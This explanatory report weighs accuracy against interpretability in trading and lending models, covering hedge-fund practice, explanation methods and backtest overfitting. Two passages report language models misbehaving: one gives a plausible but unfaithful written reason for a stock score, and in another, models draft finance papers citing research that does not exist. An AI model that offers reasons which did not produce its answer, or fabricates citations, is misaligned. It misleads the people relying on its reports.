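# Performance and interpretability in trading and financial AI, and whether requiring explanations lowers results

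## What an explanation of a financial model is, and how it could lower performance

Financial firms use statistical and machine-learning models to forecast the returns of shares and bonds, decide which loans to grant and spot fraud. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how such a model gets from its inputs to its output. Some models are short enough to fit on a printed page. Others, such as large neural networks, contain millions or billions of numerical parameters, and even their engineers cannot explain a particular forecast by tracing the arithmetic. Clients, managers and regulators often want reasons for a model's output, but investors and researchers disagree about how much requiring them lowers performance. Some hold that financial models predict best when they don't have to be explainable. Others hold that readable models are nearly as accurate, and that asking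 for reasons catches expensive mistakes.

A hypothetical hedge fund runs a model every morning that scores 100 shares. One day a shipping company scores lowest, so the fund sells that company's shares short (it borrows and sells them, and profits if the price falls). The fund's rules require a reason on file, so it records that freight rates are falling and a large loan is due soon. A hypothetical lender's model puts an applicant's chance of default at 18%. The lender rejects anyone above 15%, so it refuses the applicant and gives two reasons, late payments last year and card balances close to their limit. In either case, the reason may have helped produce the number, or other software may have attached it later. Whether requiring a reason could have made the number worse depends on which of these happened.

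### Five ways to make a model explain itself

People who ask for an "explainable" model may want any of five things: a model simple enough to read, a separate account of what an opaque model did, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, one that justifies its answer afterward, or one whose training rewards reasoning that people can follow.

The lender could refuse to use any model it cannot read. An interpretable model is one whose own structure a person can read and follow, such as a short scorecard, which adds or subtracts points for each fact about the applicant, or a small decision tree, which works through a few yes-or-no questions. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such a model as "constrained in model form" and adds that no single definition can serve every field. The constraint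 can be light, for instance a rule that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise, or heavy, for instance a limit of five variables. An opaque model is one whose route from inputs to output a person cannot follow directly. (Rudin also counts a model as a black box if its owner keeps it secret, however simple it is, but publication would cure that.)

This requirement affects the prediction directly, because the lender ends up with a different model. On the data used to build the models, the best member of a small family of models can never beat the best member of a larger family that contains it. This is the intuition behind the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the lender cares about next year's applicants, so the relevant test is out-of-sample, on data that played no part in building or choosing the model. The larger family isn't guaranteed to win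 that test, because a flexible model can fit accidents in the old data that never recur. The philosophers Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that the trade-off is often taken for granted, but they know of no proof that it exists. A proof would be hard to construct because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no exact definition. Whether the constraint lowers accuracy therefore has to be measured on data for each task.

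The lender can instead keep its opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the prediction. Rudin describes the usual kind as a second model that should reproduce most of the first model's behaviour. Other methods divide the prediction among the inputs, often by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a total. If the average risk is 10% and the applicant's predicted risk is 18%, such a method might attribute five of the extra eight percentage points to late payments and three to card balances. The explanation software runs after the model has predicted 18% and doesn't change that figure, so a post-hoc explanation cannot make the prediction better or worse.

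An explanation can change what people do with a prediction. A loan officer who reads that late payments drove a refusal, and knows that a bank error caused them, may overrule the model. A fund may forbid its traders to act on any forecast that lacks a convincing explanation. Suppose the model proposes 100 trades and a committee rejects the 40 whose explanations it dislikes. If those 40 were as good as the rest, the fund has given up 40% of its expected profit, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed. If most of them were flukes, the fund is better off. Funds do face pressure to adopt such a rule. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, write that asset managers can be averse to models they cannot interpret, even historically reliable ones, because they have a duty to understand and communicate the risks in their clients' portfolios.

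Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write an explanation before making a prediction. They write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. If the fund asks for an analysis and then a score, the model computes the score from text that includes the analysis. This intermediate text, called a chain of thought, can change the prediction. People usually want it for that reason, because written steps let the model split up a problem it would otherwise have to solve in one go. Many recent models write a chain of thought without being asked, and providers offer a setting, reasoning effort, that controls how much the model writes before answering. The text is not necessarily a good explanation. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that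 developers train the reasoning mainly by rewarding correct final answers. They also note that several commercial providers release only summaries of it. A fund that reads such a summary gets a post-hoc account of the text that affected the score.

Extra reasoning can worsen a score in the same way that it can improve one. A long paragraph on freight rates may lower the shipping company's score more than freight rates warrant, or a second pass may replace a sound first estimate with a worse one. A changed score also may not change returns. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) describe how reasoning effort affects stock scores, scores determine holdings, and holdings determine returns after costs. If the fund shorts the ten lowest-ranked of its 100 shares, moving the shipping company from 60th to 75th place doesn't change the portfolio, but moving it from 90th to 91st adds it to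 the shorts. Language models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can yield a different score on a second try, and one good result from extra reasoning may not repeat.

If the model writes the score before the reasons, the reasons cannot change that score. *The Wall Street Neophyte* (2023), an early test of ChatGPT on stock movements, took the first token of the reply as the prediction, so no later text could affect it. An instruction to give reasons can still slightly affect the score if it is in the same request as the question, because the model processes the instruction before it answers, and even a change of wording can shift an answer. A fund can avoid this by collecting the score first and asking for the reasons in a second message. It should also keep those reasons out of the model's later inputs, or they will influence later scores.

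The last option is to change the model itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) want reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", so they train a model to write solutions whose correctness a smaller model can judge. This kind of training alters the model's parameters, so it can affect any prediction, including those whose reasoning nobody reads. It rewards checkability as well as correctness, so a correct solution receives a lower reward if it is hard to check. The accuracy a model loses in this way, compared with one trained for correctness alone, is called the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose avoiding it by training one model purely for correctness and a second, a "translator", to rewrite the first model's solution in checkable form while keeping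 the answer. The readable reasoning is then, in effect, once again a justification of an answer already given, and the reader has to trust the translator.

### Faithful, plausible and legible

Whether to trust an explanation depends on its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reports what produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the two for language software and complained that researchers often conflated them. Legibility is how easily a person can follow a model's written reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues observe that researchers measure legibility inconsistently. Some test whether a human can read and follow the text, while others test whether a weaker model can use it to catch bad answers.

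Suppose the fund's language model gave the shipping company a low score only because the company came last in the list of shares, a quirk in how the model handles long inputs. The model's written explanation is that freight rates have fallen for three months and a large loan is due in March. This explanation is legible because anyone can follow it, and plausible because a portfolio manager would probably accept it. But it is unfaithful because neither fact affected the score. If the model had written "this company was last in the list", the explanation would have been legible and faithful, but no manager would have traded on it.

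The freight rates may really have fallen, and the trade may make money. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that it does not depend on whether the prediction or the explanation is correct. Good results from the people who use an explanation do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it without learning anything about how the model works.

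An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model computes them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions, but an explanation that cites race would be wrong because the first model never used it. A lender could make the same mistake with postcodes and income. Rudin thinks interpretable models avoid this problem because the model is its own explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this claim should be tested like any other. They also argue that perfect faithfulness is nearly unattainable and that researchers should measure it in degrees. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts this view.

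### Measures of performance

Whether explanation lowers performance depends on the measure of performance. Most of the evidence on trading and lending uses one or more of five measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information coefficient | Correlation between predicted and realised returns, often computed on ranks | A model ranks five shares 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and they finish 2, 1, 4, 3, 5: the coefficient is 0.8 |
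| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility of that return | 6% a year above cash with 12% volatility: 0.5 |
| Return after costs | Gain that remains once the investor has paid to trade | A 0.30% gain, less 0.10% to buy and 0.10% to sell: 0.10% |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random defaulter gets a higher risk score than a random borrower who repays | The model puts 75 of every 100 such pairs in the right order: 0.75 |
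| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (share of real cases flagged) | A model flags 50 loans, 30 of them default, and 60 loans default in all: precision 0.6, recall 0.5, F1 0.55 |

Researchers usually compute the information coefficient across all the shares on one day and then average over days. Two papers on using language models to search for trading signals, *AlphaSchema* (2026) and *AlphaDiverse* (2026), define it this way. A coefficient of zero means no skill. The 0.8 in the table is a toy figure that no real fund should expect. A coefficient of 0.05 would mean the forecasts explain about a quarter of one percent of the variation in returns across shares (0.05 squared is 0.0025). The coefficient also leaves out trading costs, which analysts quote in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Chen and Wang charge 10 basis points each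 time a position opens or closes, as in the table. A model whose forecasts improve slightly but whose holdings change twice as often can have a higher information coefficient and lose money.

For loans, random guessing would give an area of 0.5 under the ROC curve. This area does not depend on where the lender sets its limit, but F1 does, because moving the limit from 15% to 20% will usually change both precision and recall. Studies of models that predict whether a share will go up or down often report F1 as well.

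### Why small effects are hard to see in markets

Israel and colleagues give three reasons why return prediction is harder than tasks such as recognising images. First, there is little data. An investor who trades monthly has a few hundred observations for a currency or a commodity, and nobody can run an experiment to generate more. Shares tend to move together, so a thousand of them provide far fewer than a thousand independent observations each month. Second, the signal is weak, because traders who can predict a price rise buy until the price already reflects it. Third, patterns in returns change as people learn to exploit them, whereas the objects in images do not change when software gets better at recognising them.

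By their figures, a typical share has an expected return of around 5% a year above cash and a volatility of nearly 40%, which makes a Sharpe ratio of about 0.125. Harvey and Liu (2015) explain in *Backtesting* that the t-statistic, which measures how far an average lies from zero relative to its uncertainty, equals the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of periods. Researchers conventionally treat a t-statistic of about 2 as statistically significant, because luck alone would reach or exceed it, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.125, reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 takes 256 years of data. Even then, the chance of passing the test is only about even, since the measured figure will fall below its expected value half the time. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* lists neglect of this chance, called the power of the test, among common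 errors.

Suppose requiring explanations lowers the fund's return by one percentage point a year, a loss any investor would care about. The versions of the fund with and without explanations hold mostly the same shares, so assume the gap between their returns has a volatility of only five points a year. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would still take 100 years of data. After one year, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would extend roughly ten points either side of the estimate. Using daily returns doesn't help. They supply about 252 times as many observations, but the average daily gap is 252 times smaller and its volatility only about 16 times smaller, so the t-statistic is the same. A one-year trading test that detects no loss from requiring explanations is therefore compatible with a large loss or a large gain. Backtest overfitting, the choice of a strategy because it fitted past noise,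 adds bias on top of this uncertainty.

Researchers can get an answer sooner from the information coefficient. With 100 shares that moved independently, one day's coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.1, and the average over 250 days would have a standard error of about 0.006, small enough to distinguish a true coefficient of 0.02 from zero. Real shares do not move independently, so the true precision is lower, and a better coefficient does not necessarily mean more profit after costs. Lenders can compare models more easily. In a file of 100,000 loans with 5,000 defaults, a difference of 0.01 in the area under the ROC curve between two models with similar scores would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce, though results from good years may be a poor guide to how either model will perform in a recession.

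## The case for trading on signals no one can explain

People who trade on unexplained signals rarely object to explanations themselves. Jon McAuliffe, a statistician who co-founded the hedge fund Voleon, gives a typical view in *Transcript* (2023), an interview from the podcast Masters in Business. He says he loves interpretability when all else is equal, but "all else is not equal." Investors' returns come from accurate predictions, not from a complete description of how the predictions arise, so a fund that gives up some accuracy for a model it can read lowers its clients' returns.

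McAuliffe takes the point from the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman's paper on the "two cultures" of statistics contrasted people who theorise about how nature turns inputs into outputs with people who only try to predict the outputs. He put 98% of statistics in the first group, and McAuliffe guesses that finance is now split about evenly. Breiman used the term "Occam's dilemma" for the problem that everyone would prefer the simplest model, but it tends not to be the most accurate.

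### Why the profitable signals might be the strange ones

Breiman was writing about prediction in general. The argument specific to markets is that traders compete away any price move they can predict, and a pattern that is easy to explain is usually easy to find. A fund that limits itself to such patterns therefore trades on them after everyone else has. Robert Mercer of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that some signals the firm had traded for fifteen years without a break made no sense. "Otherwise someone else would have found them," he said, in a passage quoted by the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense.

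Renaissance is the favourite example because its Medallion fund averaged 66% a year before fees (The Economist, *A life's rich tapestry*). Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, excerpted in A Wealth of Common Sense's *Non-Intuitive Lessons From the Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), reports that by 1997 its researchers couldn't fully understand more than half of the signals they were discovering. A new signal did have to earn more than it cost to trade, and the single model that combined all the signals quickly showed whether it would. One signal failed this test: fine morning weather in a city tended to predict a rise on its stock exchange, but the effect was too small to cover the trading costs, which is why Renaissance let the public hear of it.

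That last detail is also a reason for caution. Outsiders see only the signals that Renaissance doesn't need, and they hear about Renaissance because it succeeded. They are much less likely to hear about a fund that traded on patterns it couldn't explain and closed after three years.

Once traders have used up the obvious patterns, the ones that remain are weak, and many may exist only in combination. For the shipping company that the hypothetical fund sold short, falling freight rates, a large loan due soon and a recent wave of buying by small investors might each predict nothing alone but together predict a fall in the share price. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. It can use thousands of these combinations at once, each contributing a little to the prediction, which is far more than any researcher could explain. Most investment research starts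 with a human hypothesis and tests it. When a machine finds something by searching the data instead, "you don't necessarily feel that you know why," Alfred Spector told the magazine Nautilus when he was chief technology officer of the hedge fund Two Sigma.

Sometimes the reason exists but arrives too late. The investor Jim O'Shaughnessy recalls in *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble (Ep. 298)* that in 2004 or 2005 his growth model began to pick tiny steel makers. It made no sense to him, but he bought them because the model said to. About seven months later he read in a business magazine that China was building the equivalent of a new Boston every month, and realised where the steel was going. A rule that required a reason first would have kept him out for those seven months. (He tells the story because it ended well, of course. A model that buys steel makers for no reason at all looks the same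 at the time.)

People can also easily produce convincing explanations that are wrong. In another of Zuckerman's stories, someone at Renaissance mistyped an order and bought five times as many wheat contracts as intended, which pushed up the price. The next day, analysts and the financial press attributed the rise to a poor harvest. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a trade is sound.

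A machine searching 161,700 combinations will find many flukes. If none of the combinations had any real predictive value, about 8,000 would still pass a conventional test of statistical significance. McAuliffe's answer is a strict out-of-sample test. Researchers set aside half the historical data before looking at any of it, build whatever models they like on the other half, then freeze every model and test it on the reserved data. There, the simplest models do badly because they miss real patterns, the most complex because they have learned noise, and the best lie in between. On this view, a fund can rely on this test, rather than an explanation, to protect it from flukes.

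Held-out data works properly as a test only once. If researchers check their models against it, adjust them and check again, they start to fit the held-out data too. The test also needs enough data. McAuliffe talks about predicting prices over the next 24 hours or 15 minutes, which gives him far more separate episodes to learn from than the few hundred months that Israel and colleagues describe. The case for unexplained signals is therefore much stronger for a fund that trades daily than for one that trades a few times a year.

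### How much AQR and Man Group have handed over

Cliff Asness used to be sceptical of machine learning but has since changed his mind. He co-founded AQR Capital Management, a $128 billion firm, and built it on factors, which are readable rules such as buying shares that are cheap relative to profits (value) or that have recently risen (momentum). Risk.net reported his earlier doubts, which were strongest where data were limited, in *AQR’s Cliff Asness: ‘machine learning worries me’*.

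By 2024 AQR's Cliff Asness had given up part of his job, deciding how much weight each factor should get. His record gave him some reason to. BNN Bloomberg's *AQR's Cliff Asness Says AI Has Now Taken Over Parts of His Job* (2024) reports that in late 2019 he said it was time to put more weight on value, which then slumped again during the pandemic. In Hedgeweek's *AI is still just statistics, says AQR's Cliff Asness*, he said that weights from a systematic method look more eclectic and don't seem to trend as much.

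In June 2025 Asness went further and told the Financial Times that AQR was "surrendering more to the machines". The paper returned to the interview in *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*. Asness admitted that AQR was using patterns its researchers sometimes could not explain, and that machine learning was helping to decide how much money to put into trades. He expected this to be "a little harder to explain" to investors in a bad period but thought it "clearly worth it". He also acknowledged that AQR's very good run had made the change easier. Martin Lueck, who co-founded the rival firm Aspect Capital, found him persuasive but still disagreed.

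AQR still limits what it leaves to machine learning. Later that month, in Morningstar's *Cliff Asness*, he explained that AQR used to judge factors about half on their results and half on whether they made sense. The second test excluded rules like selling shares when a team from the wrong football conference wins the Super Bowl. AQR still starts from factors it believes in, then uses machine learning to weight them. A machine allowed to create any factor would "gigantically overfit", he said. So for the most part, AQR still requires a rationale for its factors, but no longer for their weights. Machine learning does more than set weights, however. Bloomberg's *AQR Bets on Machine Learning as Asness Becomes AI Believer* (2025) reports that it powers about a fifth of the trading signals in the firm's flagship multi-strategy fund.

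Asness says the machine's weights have done somewhat better than human judgment, both in backtests and so far in live trading. He gave no figures, and a few years of live results are not enough to confirm a difference that modest. Bloomberg's *AQR’s ‘Hard to Believe’ Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025) reports that AQR's research in favour of very complex models is disputed.

Man Group, a London hedge fund company, offers something closer to a natural experiment because it held back a system it couldn't explain. Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) reports that around 2012 Man's engineers built a trading system that did startlingly well in simulations, but they couldn't explain its trades. Man usually moves its most promising ideas into live trading within weeks. Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee, thought "I can't tell you why" would never satisfy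 big clients after a loss, so the system stayed in testing until 2014. Then a portfolio manager, Nick Granger, gave it a little money to trade, and later more. By 2015 artificial intelligence contributed roughly half the profits of one of Man's biggest funds while controlling only a small share of its assets.

If the system would have earned similar profits in 2012 and 2013, the demand for an explanation cost the fund's clients two years of profits. But the delay also gave Man two more years to test the system, and it is hard to know how much of Granger's confidence came from that testing. Other funds that used the technology did not do as well. Bloomberg cites an index of 12 such funds that had not beaten the American stock market since 2011, though it had done slightly better than hedge funds in general. Man also had people check unusual trades, and it had a tool for working out afterwards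 why the system had made a decision.

### What a veto costs

A rule of thumb called the fundamental law of active management gives a rough idea of what a fund loses by insisting on a story for every trade. It uses the information ratio, which is a fund's average return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that extra return. The rule is:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(number of independent bets a year)

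Suppose a fund has an information coefficient of 0.02, about what it would get by being right on 51% of its bets if its gains and losses were the same size. A Wealth of Common Sense gives roughly that success rate for Renaissance. With 1,000 independent bets a year, the fund's information ratio is 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.63. If a committee rejects every bet that lacks a convincing explanation, and this removes half of them, the ratio falls to 0.02 × √500, or 0.45. If returns follow a bell curve, the fund's chance of beating its benchmark in any one year drops from about 74% to about 67%.

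This calculation assumes that the bets the committee keeps are no better than the ones it rejects. If stories do help to pick out good bets, the committee can make up for the bets it rejects. To bring the ratio back to 0.63, the surviving 500 would need an average coefficient of about 0.028, an improvement of about 41%. That is a lot to expect when people can explain even a typing error with a story about a bad harvest, but it is possible if many of the rejected signals are flukes.

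The bigger assumption is that the bets are independent. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets are equivalent to only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the fund's 1,000 bets are equivalent to about 91, and its information ratio is 0.19 instead of 0.63. The 500 bets left after the committee's veto are equivalent to about 83, for a ratio of 0.18. The veto barely lowers the ratio because the rejected bets mostly repeated the others. At this correlation, the fund can't exceed the equivalent of 100 independent bets, however many it adds.

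So the argument depends on signals that differ from one another, and funds work hard to find them. Asness describes AQR's portfolio as a thousand shares held long against a thousand sold short, with little exposure to any one industry. McAuliffe says Voleon avoids well-known factors such as value because its clients already have plenty of them. Defenders of unexplained signals can add that a committee would tend to keep the familiar trades, which other funds also hold, and reject the unusual ones. BusinessDay reports that Voleon, which says it needs no economic theory behind its trades, gained 1.2% in a September when a sudden reversal in popular factors hurt several large quantitative funds. This fits the argument, but one month proves very little.

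Independence can also disappear when a fund needs it. Peter Brown, the chief executive of Renaissance, describes two such episodes in Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023). On principle, the firm doesn't interfere with its trading systems, except in rare cases when the model seems to miss a risk. In March 2000 the head of risk control worried about the size of the firm's positions in internet stocks, and Brown told him that "the computer knew what it was doing". The dotcom bubble then burst, the firm took large losses three days in a row, and Brown offered to resign. In August 2007 many quantitative funds sold similar positions at once. The model was predicting bigger gains than Brown had ever seen, and he wanted to hold on or even buy more, but his colleagues outvoted him and the firm cut its positions before prices rebounded sharply.

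Renaissance trusted its model too much in 2000 and probably too little in 2007. But Brown argued for holding on in 2007 because he thought he could explain why prices had moved (other funds were dumping whatever they held) and why they would have to recover. Even a firm that doesn't require explanations for its signals may want an explanation when it has to decide whether to keep trading through a crisis.

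### DARPA's chart

Outside finance, a single chart helped spread the idea that more accurate models are harder to explain. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, included it in a 2016 announcement of an explainable AI programme, which began in May 2017. The chart plots predictive performance against explainability. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable technique, decision trees as the most explainable and least accurate, and techniques such as random forests (which average many decision trees) in between.

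DARPA's chart of performance against explainability does not plot any data. On the slides from the programme's industry day, which DARPA (2025) keeps online, the label on the horizontal axis includes the word "notional". Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), also call the chart notional and write only that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability. A second version of the chart adds a "new approach" meant to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

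Rudin objects that neither axis of the chart has units, so no experiment could have produced it. She adds that even with units, it would be unclear which algorithms to include. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would reveal little about readable models in general, and anyone can create an apparent trade-off by deleting parts of a complex model until it gets worse. She also thinks the chart is based on the wrong setup, in which every method gets one attempt at a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts look at their results, fix the data and try again, and a model they can read helps them do it. The improvement from this process can exceed the small differences between algorithms.

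The chart still reached investors in a 2021 CFA Institute blog post, *Machine Learning*, which reproduced the trade-off for fund managers. The post said DARPA had concluded that interpretability holds back machine learning, which is more than DARPA had claimed. It also presented Rudin's alternative and sided with her on stock selection. DARPA later treated the chart as past work in slides by the agency's Matt Turek, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, which put it under the heading "Previous State of the Art" and date its techniques to "circa 2016".

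## The case for requiring a reason before trading

Martin Lueck's firm, Aspect Capital, uses computer models to choose trades for the $9 billion it manages. In April 2026 he told the Financial Times that he needs a hypothesis behind what he trades, and that he wouldn't risk his company's reputation on positions he couldn't account for. He thinks language models can help researchers organise data, run tests and prepare presentations, but he objects to research that amounts to "here is some data, find me some relationships".

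Lueck became known for trend following, which means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling. Its rationale is simply that investors herd into and out of trades. Requiring a reason before trading barely restricts a trend follower, but it could force a fund like Voleon to give up most of its signals.

Lueck's dislike of opaque models goes back to AHL, the trading firm he founded with Michael Adam and David Harding, which Man Group later bought. He left Man in 1995, partly because he wanted to tell investors more about what drove the models. "In those days it was a black box," he said. As a founder, he presumably knew what the models did, even if the investors didn't, so Man could have solved that problem by publishing a description. AQR has a harder problem because, according to Asness, its own researchers sometimes can't explain the patterns it trades on.

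BlackRock shelved some neural-network models of liquidity risk (the risk of being unable to sell quickly at a fair price) because they were hard to interpret, according to Risk.net's *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability*. In the same article, Joseph Simonian of Natixis Investment Managers says that some firms fail with the new methods and nobody hears about it, because they never open a fund based on that work.

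Lueck's concern is mostly about responsibility for other people's money. Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models often give better results as well.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin wants people who make high-stakes decisions to use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She thinks this rarely reduces accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as income and missed payments. She has worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and financial risk, and has yet to find a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model. She thinks many researchers assume that interpretability reduces accuracy, so they never try to build an interpretable model and never test the assumption. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same complaint about most people who use machine learning. Rudin proposes, among other remedies, requiring any organisation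 that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

Her best example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made its big improvements by reading the models' results, correcting the data and its own false assumptions, and trying again. The most accurate models the team found were short.

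A fund's data can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the hypothetical shipping company splits each of its shares into ten, and the fund's data supplier misses the split. The share price drops by 90%, although nobody has lost any money. A readable model would list "price fell 90% last month" as the main reason for the company's low score, and an analyst could fix the error before the market opened. With an opaque model, the analyst would see only the low score.

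A post-hoc explanation might catch this error too, but Rudin doesn't trust such explanations. If one matched the opaque model perfectly, the fund could use it instead of the model, so any explanation of a model the fund still needs must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. When something breaks, the analyst also has two models to debug.

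Rudin's argument applies only partly to trading. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* describes high-stakes decisions as those where even one error could be too many. A fund that makes 1,000 small bets expects to lose on almost half of them, so no single bet is high-stakes in this sense, though a model's decision about the size of all the fund's positions might be. Small differences in accuracy also matter more in markets. One percentage point may not matter much to a utility deciding which cables to inspect, but losing it would wipe out the profit of a fund that is right on 51% of its bets.

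Rudin also argues, in reply to people who say that opaque models find hidden patterns, that a readable model might also find any pattern important enough to improve predictions. This is plausible for a few strong patterns but less so for thousands of weak ones, because a model that included them all would no longer be readable.

### How a search fills up with flukes

The main argument for requiring reasons in trading is that they protect against backtest overfitting. A backtest calculates what a strategy would have earned on past data, and overfitting means choosing strategies that did well in the backtest only by luck.

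Suppose a fund has 1,000 candidate signals, of which 20 really predict returns. Its test passes 5% of the useless signals and 50% of the real ones. So 49 of the 980 useless signals and 10 of the 20 real ones pass. Only 17% of the 59 signals that pass are real.

Now suppose the fund tests a signal only if a researcher can first say why it should work, which leaves 200 candidates, 15 of them real. On average, about 9 of the 185 useless signals and 7.5 of the real ones pass, so about 45% of the signals that pass are real. But the fund never tests five of the 20 real signals, so it expects to find 7.5 instead of 10.

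The value of requiring a reason depends on how much it costs to trade a false signal. If each real signal earns $2 million a year, and each signal, real or false, costs $500,000 a year to trade, the fund would lose $9.5 million a year on the 59 signals but make about $6.6 million on the smaller set. If each signal costs only $100,000 to trade, the larger set would make slightly more, $14.1 million compared with $13.3 million. A firm with very low trading costs therefore has less need to require reasons.

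The benefit depends entirely on how well the researchers choose. If they kept 200 candidates at random, about four would be real. The fund would then find two real signals instead of ten, and still only 17% of the signals that passed would be real.

Many published findings in finance fail when researchers check them. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) cites a replication of 452 published return patterns in which 65% failed a conventional test and 82% failed a stricter one. Some failed because the replication gave less weight to very small companies, so not all of them were flukes. Harvey and Liu note that people who evaluate backtests commonly halve the reported Sharpe ratio.

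### Correcting for the number of trials

A fund can also protect itself without asking for reasons, by making the test harder as it tries more signals. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced a widely used way to do this. Their method starts with the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N worthless strategies would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

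V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. For worthless strategies, this variance comes entirely from luck and shrinks as the record gets longer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. For 1,000 trials, the part in square brackets is about 3.26. With ten years of data, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies therefore has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.0, which most investors would consider very good.

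The deflated Sharpe ratio is the level of confidence that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds SR₀:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]

T is the number of returns, and SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period. The denominator adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. If a strategy's SR is above SR₀ but it has occasional very large losses, this adjustment lowers its score.

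A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over ten years of normally distributed daily returns has a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.975 if it is the best of 200 trials, which passes the 0.95 threshold that Zheng uses. If it is the best of 1,000, the figure is about 0.93 and it fails. So a fund that tests fewer signals because it requires a hypothesis first needs a lower Sharpe ratio to pass.

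The correction works only if N, the number of strategies tried, is right. A researcher who tries 1,000 strategies but reports only 200 faces an easier test than they should. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), the software logs every distinct strategy it evaluates, so N doesn't depend on anyone's estimate. Many trials are also near copies of each other, so *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the effective number of independent trials instead of the total.

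Hardly any strategy can pass with a short record. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of data. For one strategy, this put SR₀ at 0.26 a day, or about 4 a year, far above what any of its portfolios achieved.

Zheng measured how often such filters miss real signals by planting five among 35 useless ones in each simulation. The procedure could adopt one signal or none. When the real signals were weak (an expected t-statistic of about 1.4), choosing the best past performer picked a useless signal 24% of the time. A set of four filters, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, never picked a useless one, but it picked a signal in only about 5% of runs. A rule that abstained equally often at random was still wrong in 20% of its picks, so the filters' accuracy did not come only from picking rarely. With stronger signals (a t-statistic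 of about 2.5) in simulations based on real market returns, the best past performer was useless only 2% of the time, yet the filters adopted nothing in about 61% of runs.

Even a good score on such tests may barely predict future returns. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* combines the deflated Sharpe ratio with related statistics into a single grade. Zheng reports that in a real-market test, the grade's correlation with later performance was only 0.013.

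### Stories written after the result

A hypothesis can filter out flukes only if it comes before the test. Once people have seen a result, they can usually find a reason for it, as analysts did when they attributed a price move caused by Renaissance's typing error to a poor harvest. Academics call this HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known".

Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, automated the writing of economic explanations for patterns already found in data. They searched more than 30,000 accounting signals and kept 96 that passed a long series of statistical tests. Language models then named the signals and wrote three complete papers about each one, giving a different economic explanation in each paper. One signal, current assets divided by a measure of profit, was named "Operating Liquidity Margin". Some of the papers cited research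 that doesn't exist. In a later version, Novy-Marx and Velikov generated four papers per signal, one of which attributed the pattern to information spreading slowly among investors. Penn State, where Velikov works, reports that they produced nearly 400 papers in roughly 12 hours.

Many of these signals may be real, since they had passed strict tests. But a language model could presumably write equally fluent explanations for flukes. If the fund with 1,000 candidates asked for reasons only after testing, it could get one for each of the 59 signals that passed and become more confident in them, even though still only 17% would be real.

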